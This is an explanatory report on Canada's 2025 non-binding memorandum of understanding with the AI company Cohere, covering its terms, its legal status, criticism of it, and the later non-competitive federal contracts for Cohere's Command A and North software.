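# Canada's 2025 memorandum of understanding with Cohere on AI in the public service

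## Cohere and the federal government before August 2025

On 19 August 2025 the Government of Canada and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), signed a memorandum of understanding about the use of AI in the federal public service. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, and Joël Lightbound, the minister in charge of procurement, signed for the government. The government's news release, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), lists two purposes, exploring where departments could use AI and building Canada's commercial capacity to use and export it. The memorandum was not binding, and a spokesperson for Solomon said it had no "financial component", according to EverythingGP's *Ottawa taps Cohere to work on use of AI in public service* (2025). It attracted more notice than such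 agreements usually do because Solomon had already named Cohere as a company the government ought to champion, and because Cohere later won contracts without competition and the federal government committed in October 2026 to invest up to $1.6 billion in the company.

### The company and what it sells

Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, who had both done research at Google, founded Cohere with Ivan Zhang in 2019. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since. Cohere sells to businesses and governments and does not compete for consumers with a chatbot like ChatGPT. It first targeted banks, healthcare companies and professional services firms, which are heavily regulated. Frosst's motto is "ROI, not AGI", meaning that Cohere focuses on its customers' return on investment rather than joining the race to artificial general intelligence,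 or AI smarter than people.

Five days before the signing, Cohere announced that it had raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. OpenAI was reportedly worth US$300 billion. Murad Hemmadi of The Logic, a Canadian business news site, wrote in *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation* (2025) that Cohere had 450 staff and that its sales were reportedly running at US$100 million a year, up from US$35 million in March 2024. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* cites an estimate that revenue was still US$350 million below what Cohere had told investors in 2023 to expect by then. Hemmadi's *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (2025) quotes Gomez as saying in July that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present". Much of the public record on Cohere's early federal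 work comes from documents Hemmadi obtained through access to information requests.

Cohere's basic product is Command, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that produce and analyse text. Developers first train such a model on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it learns the patterns of language, and then on sample requests and answers so that it follows instructions. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its main model of that year, describes a system with 111 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model works in 23 languages, including English and French. Cohere tuned it for office work, especially for finding relevant passages in an organisation's own documents, answering from those passages, and operating other software.

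In Cohere's own tests, Command A about matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad exam of academic knowledge (85.5 against 85.7 per cent) and beat it on mathematics (80.0 against 68.5). On two tests of software tool use, it matched GPT-4o on one and was clearly behind on the other. These results were respectable for a much smaller company, though GPT-4o was by then an ageing model to compare against. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5, twelve days before the ministers signed.

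North is the product that office staff would see. They use it to search files, summarise, draft and set up AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps. If asked for a monthly spending report, it might look up the figures, put them in a table, write the accompanying text and file the result. Cohere spent 18 months building North, Konrad reported in *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed* (2025). It made North widely available only in early August 2025, after supplying customised versions to the bank RBC, the telephone company Bell and a few other large clients. By then Zhang, who runs product development, was concentrating on public-sector customers, as he told the Canadian research institute CIFAR in *Supporting the next generation of AI talent* (2025).

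Cohere's pitch to governments rests more on where its models run than on their test scores. Most people use a language model over the internet, sending their text to a data centre that belongs to the developer or a cloud company. For a department that handles tax files or intelligence reports, this means passing protected information to an outsider. Federal rules forbid public servants to put sensitive data into public tools such as ChatGPT, according to The Peak's *Parliament gets a new AI tool*. Cohere offers to install its models on the customer's own computers instead, if necessary on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. Whether a customer can afford this depends on how efficient the model is, and Command A needs only two data-centre chips (Nvidia's A100 or H100) to run.

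In The Peak's *Water cooler with Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst*, Frosst called Cohere the only major AI provider to focus exclusively on businesses and governments. That may be so, but other companies' models can also be installed privately. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it in-house, and federal programmers were already building with open models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

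### Carney's letter and Solomon's champions

Mark Carney's Liberals won the federal election of 28 April 2025. When Carney formed his cabinet on 13 May, he named Evan Solomon, a former journalist and first-time member of Parliament, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. The industry minister had largely handled AI until then, according to paNOW's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025).

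Eight days later, Carney sent his ministers a joint mandate letter (Office of the Prime Minister, 2025). He wrote that "Government itself must become much more productive by deploying AI at scale" and called for a focus on "results over spending". The letter does not name a tool or supplier, or set a savings target. It presents AI as a means rather than as one of its seven priorities. AI most directly serves the last of these, which is to spend less on government operations.

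It was unclear whether AI would deliver those savings. Solomon claimed that adoption across the economy could raise gross domestic product by up to eight per cent. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* contrasted this with a US National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found limited productivity gains from AI chatbots. Those findings apply less to agents of the kind North runs, but in mid-2025 agents had a much shorter record to measure.

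Carney described the government as a user of AI, but Solomon also saw it as a customer whose orders could help a Canadian company grow. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, he promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and set out four priorities: a larger Canadian AI industry, wider adoption, public trust, and sovereignty over the technology. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that supporting companies like Cohere meant "using government as essentially an industrial policy to champion our champions". *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the support would include funding and government contracts. Speaking of technologies with both military and civilian uses, Solomon argued that a government contract would validate a young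 company in the eyes of foreign investors. He made the general point to Hemmadi the same month, with Cohere as an example: "We should be unapologetic about championing our champions."

Canadian technology companies liked the idea. Benjamin Bergen, who headed their lobby group, the Council of Canadian Innovators, wanted Solomon to go further and told BetaKit that promoting adoption was not enough unless Canadian companies were the leading sellers. When the Canadian product is not the one that suits a department best, a minister who wants to build up a supplier and a manager who wants the best tool for the money have reason to choose differently.

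### Contracts, trials and an earlier memorandum

When Solomon gave that speech, Cohere already had a federal customer in the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cryptologic agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence, defends against cyberattacks and conducts cyber operations abroad. The agency had a contract for Cohere's technology by 1 October 2024, the date of a briefing note that officials prepared for Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, before he met Gomez. *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (Hemmadi, 2025) made the note public in June 2025. In it, the officials pointed out that Cohere could install its models "at client premises, air gapped from the original model".

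The contract's contents, price and length are secret. According to a May 2025 memo to the defence minister, David McGuinty, the agency's cyber and foreign-signals units were using AI to cope with growing volumes of data, partly with in-house tools and partly in collaboration with Cohere. The agency blacked out the details of that collaboration before releasing the memo to Hemmadi, and it was still citing national security when The Logic asked about the contract in 2026. David Ferris, the head of Cohere's public-sector business, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that language models can sort through satellite images and transcripts of intercepted communications. He was describing the technology in general, so his remarks do not show that the Canadian agency uses it this way.

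The other early user was Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation department. Its IT unit built a tool called ParlBrief to help summarize parliamentary committee meetings, a task that kept staff working overtime. The Senate and the House of Commons together have 46 standing committees, which typically meet twice a week, and departmental staff have three hours after a meeting ends to send senior officials a summary. *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes how ParlBrief works. OpenAI's open model Whisper transcribes the recording, Cohere's earlier model Command R+ writes the summary, and Mistral's Large gauges the tone of the discussion. An official then writes the final report from this material, and a manager reviews it.

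In February 2025, before trying the tool with other departments, ISED staff estimated that it would save an hour per report and 520 hours a year. Testing began in May at ISED, the Privy Council Office (the prime minister's department), Global Affairs Canada, and Employment and Social Development Canada. The testers compared AI summaries of old committee meetings with ones that people had written, so the time saving was still a forecast in July.

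ParlBrief gave Cohere only a small foothold in the federal government. ISED used Command R+ within the limits of a free trial and paid nothing for it, and its programmers designed the tool so that they could swap models. The tool was also slow to spread. In *The ParlBrief Transcription Tool*, a recorded talk that the Canada School of Public Service published in May 2026, Kelly Fletcher of ISED said the transcripts and summaries were generally accurate but the tool was still in testing. It missed important details in complex motions, repeated itself, and could write summaries only in English, a serious gap in a bilingual public service. Fletcher mentioned OpenAI's models but not Cohere's.

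In May 2025 ISED's in-house AI accelerator hosted an event, described in an internal memo as a "full-day workshop", at which Cohere demonstrated North about three months before the product's general release. Hemmadi reported in September that officials, including the IT unit, had gone on to test North for a possible pilot, and that ISED was also testing a competing platform it had built itself. It is unclear when the North tests started. Justin Simard, an ISED spokesperson, told Hemmadi in early July that the department was using Cohere's technology only for ParlBrief, so either the tests began after that or Simard did not count them as use.

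On 15 June 2025, Carney received the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Ottawa, and the two announced that each of their governments had a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The UK Government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) describes the Canadian memorandum in one sentence, under which Cohere was to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body on the risks of AI, and develop its commitment to build data centres in Canada. The federal government had already promised Cohere $240 million for computing capacity towards that commitment. The prime ministers added that both memoranda reflected "ongoing collaboration" on AI tools in security and intelligence, which is consistent with the Communications Security Establishment's contract.

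Cohere's own account of the June 2025 memorandum put the public service first. The company said it would focus on "transforming" government operations with AI, and on research with the institute into practical risks and better safeguards for AI models. BetaKit asked Cohere and the Prime Minister's Office whether any money came with the agreement, but neither had replied by the time it published. *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Cohere also declined to describe its federal work to The Logic, although Zhang had told an audience of public servants the week before that the company was "engaged" with the government "across a few departments". The UK government disclosed more about its half of the arrangement. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), published the next day, covers areas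 from public services and talent to security and defence, and states that it does not prejudice future procurement.

When the ministers signed the second Canadian memorandum in August, federal staff had been testing a Cohere model for about three months, as BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government* noted at the time. On the day of the signing, Solomon's press secretary, Sofia Ouslis, spoke more tentatively of "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation of its tools" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*). That may have described North fairly, if Simard's July statement was complete, but it does not fit Command R+, which four departments had been trying out since May.

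## What the memorandum says and what "non-binding" means

Officials have described the August memorandum publicly but have not released it. Its known terms come from the news release, Ouslis's answers to reporters, and testimony that Solomon and a senior ISED official later gave to a parliamentary committee.

### The stated terms

The Government of Canada's news release uses one sentence to cover both purposes of the memorandum, AI in the public service and Canada's commercial use and export of the technology. It does not name the departments that will do this exploratory work, or mention a trial, a report or any other result.

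The agreement, as the release describes it, covers only exploration, but the people quoted in the release were bolder. Lightbound wanted to help make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions", which implies that the government would buy them. Gomez spoke of "providing secure and sovereign AI solutions to transform public services", as if the work had already begun.

In Global News' *Ottawa taps Canadian tech firm for ideas on using AI*, Ouslis called the agreement an "early-stage collaboration" with no formal deadlines, though she said the government considered it a priority and was moving quickly. She confirmed in BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* that the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through the memorandum. She had also said that no money was involved and that testing might come later. Her statements describe talks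 that could lead to trials and then to purchases, with no date for either.

Ouslis also described the task more narrowly than the news release did. The release refers to AI technologies in general, but she told Global News that the focus was on "identifying where Cohere's Canadian-built AI tools can improve public services". Officials looking for uses for Cohere's tools may not consider whether a competitor's would work better or whether the job needs AI.

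The export aim is the vaguer of the two. Global News pointed out that the government had given no details of what the effort would involve. Ouslis told BetaKit that showing "homegrown technologies are being considered for public use" builds their credibility abroad. This is plausible, because a foreign ministry thinking of putting Cohere's models on its own secure network will want to know whether Canada trusts them, and it would look bad if Canada had never considered them. But a government purchase would be a stronger reference, and when Solomon made a similar argument in June, he was talking about government contracts. Cohere could already name RBC, Bell, Oracle and Fujitsu as partners, so a memorandum without a purchase probably added little, except perhaps with other governments.

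### The unpublished text

On 2 February 2026, Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli asked Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, whether the memorandum was public. Schaan replied, "The MOU is not a public document" (Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence*, 2026). He gave no reason, and Baldinelli did not ask for one. As of December 2026, neither the government nor Cohere is known to have published a copy. No copy is known to have been published through an access to information request either, though someone may have obtained one that way without publicising it.

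Neither the release nor the spokespeople said how long the memorandum lasts or how either side can end it. It is also unclear whether Cohere may see federal data while it looks for uses for its products, or what it could do with that data afterwards.

No one has said whether Cohere has exclusive rights of any kind. The government signed a similar memorandum with Coveo, another Canadian AI company, four months later, which is some indirect evidence against a broad exclusivity clause. However, Coveo specialises in search and recommendations for large organisations, so a narrower promise to Cohere about language models might not have prevented that agreement.

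The word "non-binding" comes from reports by BetaKit and Hemmadi and does not appear in the news release. The closest thing to an official statement of the memorandum's legal status came from Schaan, who told the Standing Committee on Science and Research that the government was not using it to buy anything from Cohere or to hire the company.

### Legal effect

Many agreements are not contracts. In Canada's common-law provinces, as in England, a court will generally enforce an agreement only if the parties agreed on its essential terms, each gave or promised something in exchange, and they intended it to have legal force. Judges infer that intention from what the parties wrote and did, not from their private thoughts. Courts presume that two businesses making a deal meant it to bind them, so parties who don't want a deal to be legally enforceable have to make that clear. Judges look at a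 document's wording even if its title is "memorandum of understanding", and a clear statement that it is not legally binding is usually enough to show that the parties did not intend it to be.

The English case *Rose and Frank v Crompton* shows how binding contracts can arise under a non-binding arrangement. An American paper dealer and its English suppliers signed a long-term arrangement stating that it was not a legal agreement and that the courts would have no jurisdiction over it. The suppliers later ended it. In 1924 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the dealer could not enforce the arrangement, but that the individual orders the suppliers had already accepted were binding contracts.

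If the federal memorandum is non-binding in the same sense, Cohere could not sue for lost business if no department ever tested North, or if every department chose a Microsoft product instead. The government could not claim damages if Cohere stopped sending engineers to meetings or moved its head office to California, and either side could withdraw. A department that bought North would need a separate contract, which would bind both sides. Parties sometimes put a binding clause into an otherwise non-binding document, most often to keep shared information confidential, and only the text would show whether this memorandum has one.

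The memorandum does not release departments from the rules on public purchasing either. Schaan told the Standing Committee on Science and Research that any department wanting Cohere's technology would have to obtain it through its "normal processes", which he said included "either the procurement or other mechanisms". He did not explain the other mechanisms. Solomon was more definite, telling the same hearing that all procurement would "follow all the processes" and go through the federal procurement department and Shared Services Canada, which runs and buys information technology for the rest of the government.

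Schaan called the memorandum "a signalling mechanism" by which the two ministers let the industry and other departments know that they considered Cohere strategically valuable. He said the government was not paying Cohere to study possible uses and report back, although Baldinelli had assumed it was.

The signal matters because one of the two ministers, Lightbound, oversees procurement. Managers choosing software are legally free to ignore his opinion of a supplier, but they know from the memorandum that buying from Cohere would please the minister whose officials handle the purchase. Competitors without a memorandum lack this recommendation.

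The other practical benefit is access to officials. By September 2025 Cohere was hiring in Ottawa, showing its products to departments, and lobbying ministers and senior officials to buy them. Hemmadi described this as an attempt to capitalise on the agreement. It is hard to tell how much of this access came from the memorandum, because Cohere was already dealing with ISED and the Communications Security Establishment, but it did give officials elsewhere in the government a reason to talk to the company.

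### Agreements with the UK, Coveo and Québec

Three similar agreements show what governments usually put into such documents, though none of them can supply the missing federal terms.

The UK Government published the full text of its June 2025 memorandum with Cohere, which is well under a thousand words. It names the British science and technology department as Cohere's partner and mentions two digital teams that might help develop and pilot tools. Most of its verbs are tentative. For example, the parties "could" identify ways to streamline administration and "may" explore joint research on AI security. The most concrete promise is that Cohere will give researchers on two government fellowship programmes access to its latest models, along with expert support.

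The last lines describe the document as voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so it does not affect existing contracts. The sentence on procurement that follows means that Cohere cannot cite the memorandum as a reason it should win a contract, and a competitor cannot cite it as proof that the government has already decided. It is not known whether the Canadian text has an equivalent sentence, which would have answered much of what Baldinelli wanted to know.

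The UK text doesn't cover duration, data, exclusivity or exit. If the Canadian memorandum is similar, publishing it might show only that the parties never addressed those questions, which would still be useful to know. The UK's publication of its own agreement with Cohere also weakens any argument that a government must keep such an agreement secret to protect its relationship with the company.

Canada disclosed more about its agreement with Coveo, a Montréal company founded in 2005, than about its agreement with Cohere. *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation*, a Government of Canada news release of 17 December 2025, gives the memorandum's period of validity as five years and names the departments that will work with the company, Shared Services Canada and ISED. A backgrounder from the Government of Canada (2025) lists the technologies they will look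 at, including AI agents, search within an organisation and personalised recommendations. The same two ministers announced this agreement, and Schaan told the committee that, like Cohere's, it was not a procurement contract. The five-year term does not commit anyone to buy Coveo's software, nor does it indicate how long Cohere's memorandum lasts.

The Coveo announcement, like Cohere's, uses language that goes further than the agreement itself. Lightbound said that Canada was strengthening its digital sovereignty by "integrating Canadian-built artificial intelligence into core government operations", and the backgrounder refers to "investing in made-in-Canada AI". The two departments had agreed only to explore and assess. Readers of either announcement could easily think that the government had bought something.

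Québec was more careful in its own agreement with Cohere, which was signed on 9 June 2026 and was the company's first with a province. The Canadian Press' *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026) quotes the province as calling the agreement "exploratory and structured", with no financial implications and no contractual commitment. It covers workshops and discussions on the "possibilities, limitations and conditions" of using AI in public administration. The federal release does not mention limitations among its aims. Québec said it chose Cohere partly because the company is Canadian and has offices in Montréal.

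McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, suggested a practical motive. The province was facing criticism over cost overruns on four healthcare software contracts, and an exploratory agreement might let it define its needs before buying. That is a sensible use of a non-binding document, as long as the government remains willing to conclude that it needs something Cohere does not sell. Hemmadi (2026), in *Quebec to explore using Cohere's AI tools in public service*, described the deal as a way to test Cohere's technology, which goes somewhat further than workshops and discussions.

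### Early criticism and the government's answers

The first complaint about the federal memorandum was that its purpose was unclear. On the day of the signing, The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, reported that there were "few details about what exactly Cohere will do". Solomon's office did not respond when the agency asked what the work would involve, and Cohere declined to give details. Ouslis gave a partial answer in her remarks about early-stage collaboration, but she did not name a department, task or product.

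Rizk's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service* collects comments from several University of Ottawa academics, which the university offered to journalists. Most of the academics liked the idea of working with a Canadian company but had reservations about how the government would do it.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor who sits on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, saw "real potential" in public-sector AI but warned that the government must attend to the particular legal obligations it owes the public. She did not list these obligations, which go beyond what a bank owes its customers. A department that refuses someone a benefit must follow a fair procedure and often has to give reasons, which is difficult if an official relied on an AI summary that left out a crucial fact. Federal institutions must also serve the public in English and French. Lightbound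 had said in the news release that working with Canadian companies would help ensure that AI was "developed and deployed responsibly", but neither he nor Solomon explained how the memorandum would do this.

Timothy Lethbridge, a professor of software engineering, supposed that the government had followed a systematic process in selecting Cohere, but said it was hard to judge the choice without seeing the proposal. There may have been no such process, since Schaan described the ministers as endorsing a company they thought important to the country and did not mention a comparison with others.

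Solomon gave his own reason in December 2025, when he told the Standing Committee on Science and Research (*Evidence*, 2025) that only the United States, China, France and Canada had large language models. He repeated the claim in February. It is wrong, since developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, among other places, have also trained and released their own. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that Cohere was the obvious Canadian candidate if the government wanted a general-purpose language model. That explains why Solomon wanted to support Cohere, but it does not show that Cohere's tools were the best ones for federal work.

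Lethbridge also worried that committing to one technology is "precarious" when the field moves so fast, and hoped that "the contract with Cohere" would deal with this. At that point there was no contract under the memorandum, and the memorandum itself cannot lock a department in because it obliges nobody to buy anything. The risk comes later, when staff have built their routines and AI agents on one company's platform and moving them would be expensive. ISED had guarded against this in ParlBrief by making the models replaceable. The government would have to decide in the contracts whether to insist on the same freedom when buying a whole product like North.

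André Vellino, who teaches information studies, thought it wise to take advice from people in the industry but wanted the government to watch for conflicts between private interests and the public good. This seems the most serious of the academics' objections, because the conflict is built into the arrangement as Ouslis described it. Cohere was to help find places where the government could use Cohere's products, and it had a strong incentive to find many. Cohere had also spent about $1 million since 2023 lobbying politicians in Canada, the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom, according to an Investigative Journalism Foundation finding cited by BetaKit. A sales pitch does no harm if officials treat it as one and test its claims against alternatives, as ISED was doing with its own platform. The government has not said whether the memorandum requires such a comparison.

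Jasmin Manseau, who lectures on business analytics, was the most favourable. He told the university that finding Canadian companies with the know-how and inviting them to think about how to modernise public services is "how I would do it." He saw uses for language models in documentation and improving office processes. But he expected success to depend on well-chosen pilots and on learning from the government's past IT troubles, neither of which the news release mentions.

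In December, Baldinelli asked Solomon in Parliament whether anything in the memorandum guaranteed that federal investments would go to Canadian companies. Solomon answered that he was proud to have invested in Cohere, but did not say what the memorandum contained. Baldinelli's question conflated the memorandum, which carried no money, with the $240 million for computing capacity, which came from another programme. The two are easy to confuse because the memorandum is not public. In February, after Schaan explained the signalling mechanism to the Standing Committee on Science and Research, Baldinelli complained about the lack of transparency and said that a person watching at home "would have no clue what you just said".

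Both Solomon and Schaan told the committee that normal purchasing rules would protect the public. But in October 2025, Solomon had told reporters that the government wanted more memoranda like Cohere's. According to Riehl's *The feds are picking Canadian tech winners through MOUs*, he said the aim was "to expedite" the procurement process for companies that the government considered strategically important. Eliot Pence, founder of the defence start-up Dominion Dynamics, suggested that a government with a memorandum in place could skip the months-long call for proposals and treat each new step with the company as an advance on the existing agreement. He was not criticizing the approach, as he hoped for similar treatment for his own company.

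Legally, Pence's theory goes too far. A non-binding memorandum gives a department no authority to buy anything, and each purchase needs its own justification under the procurement rules. But those rules allow a department to buy without competition in some circumstances, and officials who have spent months discussing one company's product are well placed to argue that only that product meets their needs.

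## From the memorandum to contracts without competition

Within about seven months of the signing, federal officials bought Cohere's software three times, and each time they recorded that only Cohere could do the job. Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's in-house AI assistant, CANChat, made two of the purchases, and ISED made the other. The contracts total about $2.6 million, including tax.

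| Date | Buyer | Product | Value | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Shared Services Canada | Command A, for CANChat | $339,000 | Non-competitive |
| 19 March 2026 | ISED | North, for up to 1,400 staff | $949,200 | Non-competitive |
| 26 March 2026 | Shared Services Canada | Cohere software, product not named | $1,356,000 | Non-competitive |

The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* for the November purchase list only software licences and maintenance. Hemmadi (2026) identified the product as Command A in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*. Shared Services used the same generic description in the government's contract database for its larger purchase in March, which could be for CANChat or something else.

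These are small sums for the federal government. Shared Services alone planned to spend $2.17 billion on IT operations in 2025–26. The Canadian Press counted roughly $831 million in federal AI agreements between January 2023 and March 2026, according to CFJC Today's *Federal government spent more than $800M on AI agreements over 3 years* (2026). That total includes a $350 million payroll contract and the $240 million for Cohere's computing capacity, and Solomon's office objected to describing the total as spending on AI tools. The Bank of Canada's agreement for Microsoft's Copilot assistant was worth $12.1 million, over four times as much as Cohere's three contracts together.

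The November licence ran out on 5 November 2026, and no renewal or newer direct contract is known as of early December. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government did not disclose the original contract until late January 2026, almost three months after it began. Shared Services may not need a renewal if its larger contract, which runs until 12 March 2027, covers the same model.

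A new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, may make the next decision. Carney launched it in September 2026, and it will absorb Shared Services, according to the official announcement quoted in *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026). Kervin (2026) wrote in *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* that the change would give procurement a bigger role in modernising the government.

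### What staff use the tools for

CANChat works much like ChatGPT. Staff use it to summarise documents, draft and edit text, prepare for meetings and produce rough translations, which a professional translator must review. By February 2026, about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up. Scott Davis, chief financial officer of Shared Services, told the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates in May that all public servants would have access within a year, though he asked not to be quoted on the exact timeline.

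Command A is one of several models available. When Hemmadi looked at the department's guidelines in February, they recommended a version of Meta's Llama for professional correspondence, Google's Gemini for summaries, coding and images, and OpenAI's GPT-5 for multi-step problems such as research. They suggested Cohere's model for generating text and running AI agents, and noted that it works in English and French. No figures are known for how often staff choose each model, so the contract is weak evidence of how much they rely on Cohere.

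Cohere promotes its models mainly as safe for sensitive data, but CANChat does not yet make much use of this either. Shared Services Canada's *Using CANChat* forbids users to enter personal information or anything above the unclassified level. The department plans to raise the limit to Protected B, a category that covers much of the personal information departments hold. Until it does, CANChat will not be much help with something like an individual's benefits file.

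ISED's purchase of North is the larger change in how people work. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees would get access. Peter Wall, a spokesperson for Solomon, listed the uses as "search, summarization, drafting, decision support, and task automation". Wall called it a "real-world, at-scale deployment", and Cohere's head of Canadian public-sector work, Sohail Manoussi, said it would provide a "technical blueprint" for the rest of the government. It is too early to call it a blueprint because no results from the deployment are known. The 1,400 figure is the maximum number of users and doesn't show how many people have found North useful.

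### What the prices suggest

Neither department has published a unit price, but the totals are suggestive. What follows is inference from the arithmetic.

Many AI companies charge by usage. Shared Services instead pays a flat fee for a single "instance", or running copy, of Command A, its spokesperson Nick Wells told Hemmadi. The $339,000 is exactly $300,000 plus Ontario's 13 per cent sales tax. The department's March contract is exactly four times as large, or $1.2 million before tax. That would fit four more copies at $300,000 a year each, and Wells had said in February that the arrangement "may expand as we continue to onboard more users". But the figures would also fit a round price for some other Cohere product.

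The Government of Canada's contract database lists ISED's contract at $949,200, while *PR22111*, the award notice on the federal purchasing website CanadaBuys, lists it at $965,790. Both figures equal $840,000 before tax, the first at Ontario's rate and the second at Québec's combined rate of 14.975 per cent. The two records probably use different rates because ISED has its offices in Ottawa, while the officials who handled the purchase work across the river in Gatineau, Québec.

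If ISED uses all 1,400 places, the $840,000 comes to $600 per person a year, or $50 a month. Cohere typically charges for North by the user, so it may have calculated the price in roughly this way. If only half of those people use North, the cost per actual user doubles. By contrast, the flat fee of $300,000 came to about $26 for each of CANChat's 11,500 users in February, before the cost of the computers and the other models.

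### The rule that allowed direct purchases

The Government Contracts Regulations require departments to invite bids except in emergencies, for small purchases, when inviting bids would be against the public interest, or when only one supplier can do the work. Officials chose the last exception for all three Cohere contracts.

Canada's trade agreements impose a separate test, allowing "limited tendering" (a purchase without open competition) only for listed reasons. Shared Services gave "Exclusive Rights" as its reason for both contracts, and the CanadaBuys notice for North also lists that reason. However, the database entry for North shows no reason and no applicable trade agreements, while the notice lists thirteen agreements. One of the two records presumably contains a clerical error.

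Only Cohere can license Cohere's software, but Microsoft likewise has exclusive rights to Copilot, and almost every software company could say the same of its own product. If exclusive rights were enough, departments would hardly ever have to hold a competition for software. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement therefore also requires that there be no reasonable alternative or substitute, and it forbids governments to use the exception to avoid competition or protect domestic suppliers. The agreement applied to both of Shared Services' contracts and is on the CanadaBuys list for North.

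An exception is easier to justify for CANChat than for North. Shared Services was adding Command A to the models it offered, and could still offer other companies' models. Cohere was also the obvious choice if the model had to be Canadian. However, that requirement is awkward to rely on under an agreement that rules out protecting domestic firms. Trade agreements exclude some purchases, including ones that involve national security, but officials recorded no exclusion for these contracts.

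North is one of several office tools. ISED had been testing a competing platform built by its own staff, and many public servants already had Copilot or CANChat. ISED may have had a technical requirement that none of these met, such as a way to build agents that work with its internal files on its own hardware. Such a requirement would justify the purchase, but the department has not published one.

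Shared Services describes non-competitive contracts as occasional and says they go through the same rigorous review as competitive ones. Shared Services Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)* (2026), a briefing for that May hearing, lists urgency, intellectual property and national interest among the possible grounds for them. The briefing also says that when the department needs one manufacturer's equipment, it sometimes holds a competition among authorised resellers. Such a competition puts at least some pressure on the price, but the Cohere contracts had only one bidder each.

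### Two lists of suppliers

Shared Services had already started a competition for this kind of product. In January 2025 it invited suppliers of "commercially-available generative AI productivity tools" to qualify to sell to departments. It approved IBM, Microsoft, OpenText, the Ottawa start-up Copoly.ai, and a partnership between the software company Factr and the recruitment firm Altis Technology. Cohere was not on the list, possibly because North did not go on general release until August 2025. An internal memo obtained by Hemmadi set out a plan to reopen the process in spring 2026 so that other vendors, "including Cohere", could qualify.

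The outcome of that plan is unclear. In the May 2026 briefing, Shared Services said it had signed five framework agreements for AI tools that work with Microsoft 365, all with "Canadian vendors". It said a competition for AI productivity tools was still under way, with five pre-qualified Canadian vendors according to one passage and three according to another. The briefing does not name any of them, and there is no public sign that Cohere has qualified. By then ISED had bought North directly.

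The word "Canadian" does little to identify the vendors, because officials may have counted the Canadian subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM, which are American. The federal procurement department did something similar with Procura, a chatbot for businesses that want to sell to the government. Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, found that the department had told Parliament that three contractors on the project were based in Ottawa, although all three had their headquarters abroad. Collins put the contracts at $1.2 million. The government's preference for Canadian suppliers evidently does not always apply to AI work of this size.

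Departments also had a competitive way to buy from Cohere. The procurement department keeps a separate *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers*, and Cohere is in its top band, alongside Microsoft, Google, IBM and OpenText. Suppliers in that band can receive contracts of up to $37.5 million before tax. Departments can use the list to run a shortened procurement process, and CanadaBuys' *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List* specifies that opportunities "will be competed amongst the pre-qualified suppliers". The date Cohere joined the list is not public, but if it was before March 2026, ISED could have invited a handful of companies to bid for its 1,400 places without opening the competition to the whole market.

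### Arguments for and against buying directly

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Shared Services signed its first contract with Cohere 79 days after the memorandum, while parts of the competition it began in January 2025 were still under way sixteen months later. AI models go out of date quickly, so a department that takes two years to choose one may end up with an obsolete product.

The contracts are also small and last only a year, so a bad choice would not cost much. Spending $840,000 to find out whether AI agents are useful to 1,400 officials could be good value, provided ISED measures the results and is willing to stop. And if Solomon is right that a government contract reassures foreign buyers, Canada benefits somewhat from being an early customer even if the software is only adequate.

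That last argument supports preferring Canadian companies, but it doesn't justify skipping competition. Since December 2025, the federal Buy Canadian policy has given eligible Canadian suppliers an advantage when officials evaluate bids. At first it applied only to purchases of $25 million or more, and since June 2026 it has applied to those of $5 million or more. In a competition the size of ISED's, the policy would have given Cohere no advantage over Microsoft.

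The main risk for taxpayers is at renewal. If ISED staff have come to depend on North by March 2027, the claim that only Cohere can do the job, which was doubtful in 2026, will be more convincing. CANChat carries less of this risk because users can switch models from a menu. The government has had a further reason to favour Cohere since October 2026, when it committed to invest in the company.

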